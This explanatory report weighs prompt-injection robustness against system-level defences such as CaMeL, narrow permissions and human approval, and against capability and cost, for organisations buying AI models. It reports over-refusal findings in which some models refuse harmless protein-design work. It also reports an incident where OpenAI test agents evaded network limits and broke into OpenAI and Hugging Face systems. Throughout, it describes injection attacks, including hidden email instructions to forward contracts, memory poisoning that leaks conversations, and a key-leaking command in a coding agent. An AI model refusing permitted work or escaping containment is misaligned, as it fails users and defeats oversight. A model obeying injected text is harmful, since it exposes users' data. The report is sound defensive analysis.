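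Within a model family, capability was a better guide to robustness. Among Anthropic's three models in the Arena, attempts succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. *I-HITL* (2026), which tried the same injections on ten models, also found that more advanced GPT and Gemini models generally resisted better than less advanced ones in the same family.

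The Arena's forerunner, the Agent Red Teaming challenge of spring 2025, had already produced exceptions. It was larger, with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and mixed prompt injections with direct attacks by the user. Gray Swan (2025) reported that attackers succeeded in 4.23% of attempts against OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, compared with 2.41% against the older GPT-4o. When o3-mini was set to reason harder, the rate rose to 4.75%.

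More recent Claude models provide another exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a coding test in which an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, and in 0.3% against the smaller Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's rate was higher because a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests kept passing its work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8. A customer who had paid for Fable 5.1 would therefore have had the older model's weaknesses, which capability scores would not have shown.

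### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot process images. Every model faced nearly the same list, so the results depend much less on who happened to attack which model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

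The rates are much higher than in the competition because the list contains only attacks that had already succeeded against some model. The list also favours the robust models because few of its attacks were originally collected against them, with 44 from attempts on Opus 4.5 compared with 344 from attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks transferred mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks on weak models rely on simple tricks, while those that defeat strong safety training exploit something more basic about how models follow instructions.

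Most organisations are not important enough for anyone to design an attack for them, so they are more likely to meet one that somebody developed elsewhere and sent to thousands of inboxes. A model that resists reused attacks therefore offers them real protection. The firm with the email assistant has good reason to prefer such a model even if a specialist could eventually break it.

But weaknesses shared across models limit what a buyer can gain by switching. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore called for defences in the surrounding system as well. Attacks often carried over in the 2025 challenge too, with 15% to 50% working on other models, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

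### From a competition to a purchase

Unlike a stranger sending an email, participants in the Arena could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on what one hidden message can achieve. I-HITL warns that new attacks keep emerging, so even this bound may not hold.

To predict how often a product will fail, the buyer has to estimate how many attacks it will face, because the rates don't include this. Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the 0.5% applies to attempts by people competing for prizes, and nearly all of a firm's email is harmless.

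A buyer choosing between models needs the ranking to be right more than the exact rates. Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few skilled attackers concentrating on one model could have made it look weak. The researchers reply that most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and that models with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. The ranking also stayed largely the same throughout the competition, and its main features reappeared when the researchers reran the attacks. This is good evidence that Opus 4.5 was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is less useful for separating two models a few tenths of a point apart, especially because each attack normally ran only once per model and often failed on a second try.

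Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The organisers switched it off to be fair to models that lack it, but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving it on probably doesn't explain Gemini's last place, since reasoning seemed to help in the one direct comparison, where rerun attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. The relative difference was much larger in Anthropic's later tests of computer use, where attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning and 3.57% without. In one coding test, however, Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning on. A buyer should therefore look for results in the setting it plans to use.

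The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally place around their models, so the Arena compares the models alone. This comparison is useful to a buyer that plans to build its own safeguards. But a hosted service may include the vendor's filters, and a buyer that plans to use the service without adding safeguards might do better with a less robust model and a good filter.

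A more awkward problem is that the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers paid for the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best overall. Google, whose model did worst, had no co-author. However, the models had anonymous names, which made it hard for participants to favour any developer, and staff from CAISI and the UK institute also worked on the study. Involvement didn't guarantee a good result either. Amazon helped with the scenarios, but its Nova 1 Premier was among the easiest models to hijack, and Meta's SecAlign, which researchers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was in the weaker group. The sponsorship is a reason to want independent confirmation, but nothing in the published results suggests that the sponsors fixed the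 ranking.

A patient attacker can also shrink a robust model's advantage. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Success rates against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. Opus 4.5 still did better, but a firm that expects a determined attacker would hardly want to rely on any of these models.

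### How quickly the ranking ages

The Arena's 13 models date from 2025, and few buyers would now consider them for a new system. The study also ran the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that had not taken part, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were chosen from those that had succeeded against its predecessor. But even if all 344 had worked again on the older model, its rate on the remaining attacks would have been about 37%. A buyer that rejected Google's models because of the Arena's headline result would already have been relying on outdated evidence when the study appeared.

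Gray Swan has since turned the competition attacks into a benchmark and kept running competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses results from July, and Anthropic's September system card gives results on a newer set of 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, covers a competition that ended on 27 November 2026. The table adds these results to those from the two earlier competitions.

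| Test | A strong result | A weak result | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming, spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, 1.47% | Llama 3.3 70B, 6.49% | Single attempts |
| Arena, published March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% | Single attempts |
| Injection benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 43.9% | Success within 15 attempts |
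| Injection benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1.0% | Most models from other developers, 24% to 53% | Success within 15 attempts |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% | Single attempts |

Large differences between models have therefore lasted through several generations, which supports the case for comparing them. The ranking has been less stable. Claude models led four of these tests, but an OpenAI model was the hardest to break in Gray Swan's November competition. Gray Swan's competitions include both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so that result doesn't necessarily show which model is safest for reading email. Google has also moved up, and in September its Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from any developer other than Anthropic, with a 9.2% attack success rate within 15 attempts. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, describes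 its *FrontierBreach* test as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

Changing the attacks can move a score even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5's score went from 2.0% within 15 attempts in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan updated the benchmark and Anthropic changed the conditions for testing its models.

Researchers without a stake in Gray Swan's tests also find differences between models, though the size depends heavily on what they compare. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old open-weight model, so a firm choosing among current leading models should not expect such a wide gap. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested five models with attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of trying to replace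 it. Without defences, success rates ranged only from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Robustness training may have taught models to recognise an obvious injected command better than a subtle change to the user's task.

A model that resists most injections can still fail at ordinary tasks while under attack. *INFUSE* (2026) found that injections took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An email assistant with this problem would keep the contracts safe but often fail to produce the morning summary. A buyer should ask for both the injection success rate and the task completion rate under attack.

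### Whether buyers can push vendors to improve

Buyers notice a model's price and the quality of its answers, but they may never see the attacks it resists. A vendor that spends money on robustness therefore gains little unless customers can compare its models' robustness with that of rival models. If customers do compare, the vendor with the better record can win business, which gives the others a commercial reason to catch up.

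In early 2026, customers could not easily compare models' robustness. VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic published attack success rates for different kinds of agent. OpenAI published benchmark scores but did not break them down by type of agent or give results for repeated attempts. Google described its improvement over earlier models but published no absolute rates.

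More figures are now available. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on 78 models, and other developers have begun to publish results from its injection tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes such results but cautions against using them to compare models, because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on Claude models.

Vendors have also worked on robustness. OpenAI built an automated attacker to find weaknesses so it could train its models to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which could no longer measure progress. Yet in the same month, Gray Swan's benchmark put the chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts at 20.0%, barely better than its predecessor's 20.8%. A buyer that specified a hard test would have given OpenAI more reason to improve than one that accepted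 any robustness test.

None of this shows that buyers caused the improvement. Developers have other reasons to prevent attacks, including their reputations and their own use of agents. Current procurement rules seldom require injection results, so the argument from incentives is mostly a prediction about what would happen if large customers such as GSA started asking for them.

Buyers could also end up rewarding models that resist only known attacks. The developers that took part in the Arena received the successful attacks on their own models and could train on them, so a later model might resist those attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. Gray Swan keeps part of its data private and planned to hold new competitions every quarter. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the latest version offers $300,000 in prizes. New attacks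 make it harder for a vendor to improve its score without making its model more robust.

Market pressure is likely to work better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how much it cost to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It cost less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. Someone who wants that kind of help can use the weakest model, whatever responsible companies buy. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard for all developers, built from defences that some already use. With prompt injection, the attacker has to attack whichever model the victim has chosen. A firm that picks a more robust model for its email assistant therefore gets the protection itself, even if no other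 customer asks for robustness and the vendor never changes anything.

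## The case for relying on system design instead

Even if a firm chooses the most robust model for its email assistant, a hostile email can sometimes hijack the assistant. People who put system design first think the firm should assume this will happen and limit what a hijacked assistant can do. They would spend less effort comparing models and more on keeping the firm's contracts from leaking when the model fails.

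### Treating the model as untrusted

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a clear statement of this view by David C. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. They can't do this inside a language model, so David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds privileges that an attacker lacks, and developers cannot reliably stop the attacker from tricking it into using them.

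He advises designers to ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker could use the assistant's tools directly, and then to restrict those tools with ordinary software, which applies a rule the same way every time. He also warns buyers about products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, write that the model "must be treated as an untrusted component". They compare it to a program on a computer, where the operating system checks each request to open a file or use the network in case the program is malicious. They accept that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences, but they don't want security to depend on robustness alone. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the largest comparison of models, also don't think that choosing a good one is enough. They call for defences outside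 the model and recommend designs that limit what agents can do and stop untrusted text from steering them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a broader argument, mainly about misuse. They point out that a phishing email is itself an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

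They think their argument applies "less strongly" to problems such as prompt injection, and the email example shows why. The assistant has most of the context it needs, because the employee asked for a summary and a stranger asked it to forward contracts. A well-trained model can often detect the mismatch. A reply to the essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, which seems right for prompt injection.

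### What a persistent attacker can expect

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. At 0.5%, the lowest success rate in the Arena, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 39% chance in 100. At 8.5%, the highest rate, those chances rise to about 59% and almost 100%. The more robust model therefore gives good protection against someone who sends ten emails but very little against someone who sends 500, because the chance of at least one success reaches 92%.

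But the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the Arena's 37 scenarios. Suppose that participants spread their attempts evenly and that those 13 scenarios were equally weak. The success rate in each would be about 1.4%, so 100 attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success in each weak scenario and no chance in the others. The average across all 37 would be 27%, well below the 39% from the formula. A firm would want to know whether its own assistant resembles the weak scenarios, but it can't learn that from the overall rate.

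Gray Swan's test of very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 shows the same effect. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%. It was presumably lower because some targets were much harder than others.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also make the risk look too low. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models that each had originally worked on, the attacks worked again at least half the time. An attacker who sends one such message to five employees has about a 97% chance of success with at least one of their assistants, if those five outcomes are independent. The attacker can also rent the same hosted model and practise on it privately, so the firm may never see the failed attempts. The attacker would still have to guess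 how the firm has set up its assistant, and David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine an attack against the real system. He therefore recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, which could give the firm an early warning.

### Narrow permissions

The simplest way to limit the damage is to give the assistant fewer powers. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the firm can't open its contracts or send mail as an employee, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while reading the stranger's message.

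The firm could connect the assistant to the inbox but not to the folder of contracts, and let it save draft replies but not send them. A hidden instruction to forward the contracts would then produce a strange draft at worst. However, employees would have to find attachments and press "send" themselves.

Permissions prevent data leaks only if they cover every way an agent can send data out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running one that checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys through the address lookup that this command triggers.

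### Separating reading from deciding

A more ambitious approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

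In one pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything. If an employee asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can't add another step or change the recipient, although it can change what the email says.

Another pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which can return only a very restricted answer. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Each copy reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can make its copy wrongly identify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent handles the other files.

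CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, takes this separation further by having a model write a complete program before anyone opens the untrusted text. If an employee asks the email assistant to send a summary of the morning's messages to a manager, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets a summary and sends it to the manager.
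2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. The planning model never sees either.
4. The software tracks where each piece of text came from and checks the firm's rules before using a tool. One rule might be that text from confidential files can go only to people with permission to read them.

A message that asks for the contracts no longer has any effect, because the model that reads it can't send anything and the program contains no step that fetches contracts. But a message could still cause the second model to leave a contract deadline out of the summary, so the firm still depends on that model's robustness for reliable summaries.

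### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. They adapted the AgentDojo benchmark and ran 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal on each of five models. They left out the rules in step 4, so the results show the effect of the separation alone. The table gives the share of combinations in which the attack succeeded.

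| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These results strongly support the case for system design. GPT-4.1 was by far the easiest model to hijack, and with CaMeL it was almost as safe as the others. However, the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed even against GPT-5.5.

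The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from an outside source into the instructions it gave another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues developed a successor, Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside text between agents through separate channels. None of the attacks succeeded against it.

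The protection substantially reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

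Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it. CaMeL can do so only if the planning model included that step in the plan. A buyer that adopts such a design therefore has good reason to pay for a capable model, since better planners fail fewer tasks, and less reason to pay for a robust one.

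The drawbacks are greater when the agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice appearing. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the simpler office tasks in AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker could still choose between branches already in the plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicked through to a malicious website.

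Other designs may allow agents to complete more tasks. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which enforces rules at the operating-system level, where it can observe what the agent does. In tests by Argus's developers, CaMeL was the strongest alternative and defended almost as well, but it completed considerably fewer tasks. Independent tests would be useful because the developers were comparing their own system with a rival.

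### Asking a person first

Human confirmation is easier to add. Before a consequential action, the software shows the employee what the assistant is about to do and waits for approval. It should take details such as the recipient's address and the names of attached files directly from the action, because a hijacked model may give a misleading description.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that constant requests for approval defeat much of the purpose of automation. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users may not understand what they are approving. An employee who has to confirm every reply will probably soon stop reading the requests. The firm would do better to require confirmation only when the assistant wants to send a file to a new address outside the firm. Such requests should be rare, and they would catch the theft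 of the contracts. Confirmation wouldn't help with the missing deadline, because leaving something out of a summary isn't an action that anyone can approve.

### What a more robust model still adds

Defenders of model selection reply that a more robust model still reduces risk when other safeguards are in place. Suppose a model follows 8.5% of hostile messages, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful actions that result. If the two fail independently, their failure rates multiply, and 0.85% of the messages succeed. With a model that follows only 0.5%, the share that succeeds is 0.05%, which is seventeen times lower. In practice the failures may coincide, because attackers can design a message to get past both the model and the filter.

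Strict permissions limit what an attacker can do, whichever model the firm has chosen. If an assistant can't send email, a hostile message can't make it email the firm's contracts. The model's robustness matters most for actions the firm can't forbid because the assistant needs them to do its work. A customer service assistant, for example, has to reply to strangers and look up their orders, and an attacker could misuse those abilities.

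The software around the model can also fail. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI was testing agents with some of the model's own safeguards switched off. The agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software, then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. Christodorescu and colleagues blame gaps in the containment and still think containment can work. But a buyer is unlikely to build better containment than OpenAI did, which is a good reason to want a model that rarely tries to do harm.

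*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of model matters to security when the rest of the application stays the same. The team, from the AI security company Lakera and the UK's AI Security Institute, built ten simulated applications, including a legal assistant and a coding tool. For each one, they recreated the point at which the attacker's text reaches the model, so that only the model varied. They collected attacks from 947 recruited players in a closed trial of an online game and replayed the 210 strongest against 34 models in a benchmark called b3.

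Each response received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched what the attacker wanted, so the averages are not attack success rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model overall. With reasoning switched on, the published averages ranged from 0.20 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3-32B. Part of the gap may come from filters that providers place around hosted models, since the open-weight models ran without them. Rankings varied with the type of attack, which is another reason for a buyer to look at the results closest to its own use.

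*INFUSE* found similar results for agents that work through a command line. Across 19 models running in the same software, attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. In cases where attacks often worked, one simple protection, adding security instructions to the prompt, cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although its effect on ordinary tasks varied between models. A firm with an ordinary agent could therefore gain a lot from changing its model and from changing its prompt.

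Bazinska and colleagues suggest that the type of defence shouldn't influence the choice of model, because Haiku 4.5 remained the most secure both when they strengthened the prompt and when they had each model check its own output. Their results don't support this for strict designs, because both protections rely on the model itself and they tested no external ones. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced a gap of 36 percentage points between models to half a point. The choice of model may therefore hardly matter for the attacks that a strict design blocks, though it matters a great deal when the surrounding system is weak.

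### Requests that a strict design cannot handle

Strict designs work best when the user says exactly what they want. A planning model can write the program for "Send today's schedule to my boss" in advance, because the request specifies the action and the recipient. But for "Deal with whatever this client is asking for", the agent has to read the client's message to find out what to do, so a design that stops the message from influencing the agent's actions prevents it from doing the task.

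*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the defence. Some system-level defences held up, but most of the ten either let attacks through or made the agent considerably less useful. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content the agent was reading. The paper also notes that people typically leave details to the agent, because that is much of the reason for using one.

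A firm that wants its assistant to handle open-ended requests therefore has to accept more risk or do without the feature. David C would advise it to consider doing without. If the firm goes ahead, the model has to decide which instructions in a message to follow, so its robustness matters most in this case. The firm could also divide the work, using a strict design for routine summaries and requiring an employee's approval for any action requested in a client's message.

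### Products the buyer cannot redesign

An organisation that builds on a hosted model or runs downloaded weights can adopt any of these designs if it has the engineers. One that buys a finished product, such as Microsoft Copilot, can change the product's settings and limit the data it can access, but can't add a design like CaMeL to it.

Vendors do get these designs wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven attacks on agents, mostly in commercial products such as Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor. In every case, information could flow where it shouldn't. In the ChatGPT app for Mac, for example, a hostile document or website could plant instructions in the feature that remembers a user's preferences. The app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker. A customer that had chosen ChatGPT for the robustness of its model would still have been exposed to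 this flaw, and only OpenAI could fix it.

The buyer of a finished product can't follow the advice to rely on system design, but it can compare vendors' designs. It could ask each vendor what the product can do after reading a stranger's message, and which of those actions need approval. It could then attack the whole product during a trial, using harmless test files in place of real contracts. Whether a file leaks depends on the model and the software together, so the buyer can compare products this way without knowing which model each one uses.

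## The case for putting capability and cost first

Testing products with planted attacks takes time, as does studying other people's tests, and some buyers would spend that time elsewhere. They would use robustness at most to reject models that are very easy to hijack, then choose among the rest by how well they do the work and what they cost.

The case for putting capability and cost first is strongest where a model reads little text from outsiders. A manufacturer that uses a model to translate its own manuals gives outsiders few places to hide an instruction. If the model mistranslates one page in fifty, somebody has to find and correct those pages every week. A model that resists attacks better but makes more of these mistakes would be a bad purchase.

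Even a firm that reads strangers' messages may have more urgent problems than its choice of model. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) draws on a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. About one in five had a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM concludes that these incidents were "less about model selection" than about security around the model. Common causes included compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud accounts, and an attacker who gets in that way may not need to fool the model.

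IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors. This doesn't show that robustness makes no difference, because each group could contain both robust and weak models. IBM also sells products for securing the surrounding systems. Even so, a firm without access controls should add them before it pays extra for a robust model.

### Licences for a dollar or less

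US federal agencies have recently had an unusually strong reason to choose models on price. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Within weeks it agreed the same price for Claude and $0.47 per agency for Gemini. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, described this as a chance to try something that "previously might have been cost prohibitive", and 43 agencies signed up within a few months, according to Federal News Network. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

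Price clearly influenced whether agencies bought. They had less reason to choose among the three on price, since the most robust one would have cost at most 53 cents more. But any vendor without such a deal had to compete with products that cost almost nothing.

The prices have since moved apart. GSA's *Buy SI* (for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI) listed these offers on 25 November 2026:

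| Product | Price to a federal agency | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 | March 2027 |

The ChatGPT offer has no minimum spend, so agencies pay only for what they use. An agency with thousands of busy users could still face a large bill for ChatGPT or Claude, while Gemini would cost it less than a dollar until February. To justify the more expensive product on robustness alone, the agency would have to value the extra protection at almost the full amount of the bill. GSA's buying advice on the same page covers identifying the agency's needs, running a pilot, protecting data, consulting the relevant officials and managing usage costs. It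 requires security authorisation for cloud services but doesn't include comparing how well models resist attack.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised GSA's neutrality terms, thinks the promotional prices hid the real costs. Staff get used to a tool and build their work around it, and "most people just stay with whatever it is", she told a webinar that FedScoop covered. She argues that agencies should have secured good terms before the discounts ended, because they would lose their bargaining power at renewal. The same habit could affect security, because an agency that chose a model on price when attacks were rare may still be using it once attacks become common, and would have to retrain its staff to switch.

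### Refusals of legitimate work

Caution can also make a model less useful. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured this for protein design, where a request for a new medicine can look much like a request for help with a toxin. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, each set describing the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. They put every prompt to 19 models five times, and three AI judges classified the answers.

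The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these same prompts. Some refusals may have been right, given the toxins involved, so the researchers also scored how well each model distinguished high-risk prompts from harmless ones. Their measure, Youden's J, is in effect the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting high-risk prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones.

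For a company that automates protein design, one refusal can stop a whole chain of calculations. Weidener and colleagues, who work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, had run into such refusals themselves. They are not neutral, but they published their prompts for others to check.

They found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through other providers'. Claude models had led most of the prompt-injection comparisons, so a laboratory that chose purely on those results could end up with a model that wouldn't do its work. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, so the researchers attribute them to the service as a whole rather than to the model's weights. Anthropic has also sent most biology and chemistry requests for Claude Fable 5 to a different model by default, according to Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter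 for investors and executives. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their safeguards catch some harmless requests.

The conflict may extend beyond biology. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and how often it refused harmless requests. But those safety scores measured whether models refuse harmful requests from their users. A model can ignore a stranger's instruction in an email without becoming more likely to refuse the employee who asked for a summary. Wrongful refusals are therefore a good argument against choosing models for high jailbreak scores, but a much weaker one against choosing them for resistance to prompt injection.

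Most businesses would also see far fewer refusals than a protein laboratory. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, from ten public collections. The models answered almost everything in the older tests for wrongful refusals. A retailer choosing a model to summarise customer complaints would probably see few wrongful refusals, and could check by running a few hundred of its own complaints through each candidate.

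### Freedom from the vendor's decisions

Open-weight models appeal to buyers who want low prices and control. These buyers can keep their documents on their own machines, avoid usage charges from a model provider, and continue running the same model after its developer stops supporting it.

This control became more valuable in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Silicon Sands News describes how Anthropic suspended both models worldwide for eighteen days because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A company running downloaded weights would have kept working. Chinese regulators have also discussed restricting overseas access to their country's best models, but no regulator can recall weights that a company has already downloaded.

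Over one year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and US models made up 36.5%. The newsletter warns against reading too much into these figures, because a student's download counts the same as a bank's. It also notes that a free model still needs hardware, updates, security reviews and specialist staff.

Some open-weight models did badly in the injection tests, so depending on the model, the buyer may be accepting more risk of attack in return for less risk of losing access. A firm that worries mainly about another suspension could instead keep a second hosted model ready. Silicon Sands News recommends measuring how many days moving working systems to a different model would take, which would be useful whichever kind the firm buys.

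### An illustrative comparison of losses

Whether a more robust model is worth its price depends on how much harm it prevents. A firm can estimate this by multiplying five numbers:

yearly loss = documents read × share that are hostile × attack success rate × share of successes that outer controls miss × damage per success

Suppose the firm with the email assistant has 200 staff, and the assistant reads 1,000,000 messages a year, ten of them hostile. Outer controls, such as limits on where files can go, miss 20% of the attacks that fool the model, and each attack that gets through costs $200,000. These inputs are invented for illustration, but the attack success rates, 0.5% and 8.5%, are the lowest and highest in the Arena.

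With the robust model, the ten hostile messages lead to an average of 0.05 successful attacks a year, of which 0.01 a year get past the outer controls. The expected annual loss is $2,000, compared with $34,000 for the weak model. The firm should therefore choose the weak model if a lower price, better work or both make it worth at least $32,000 a year more.

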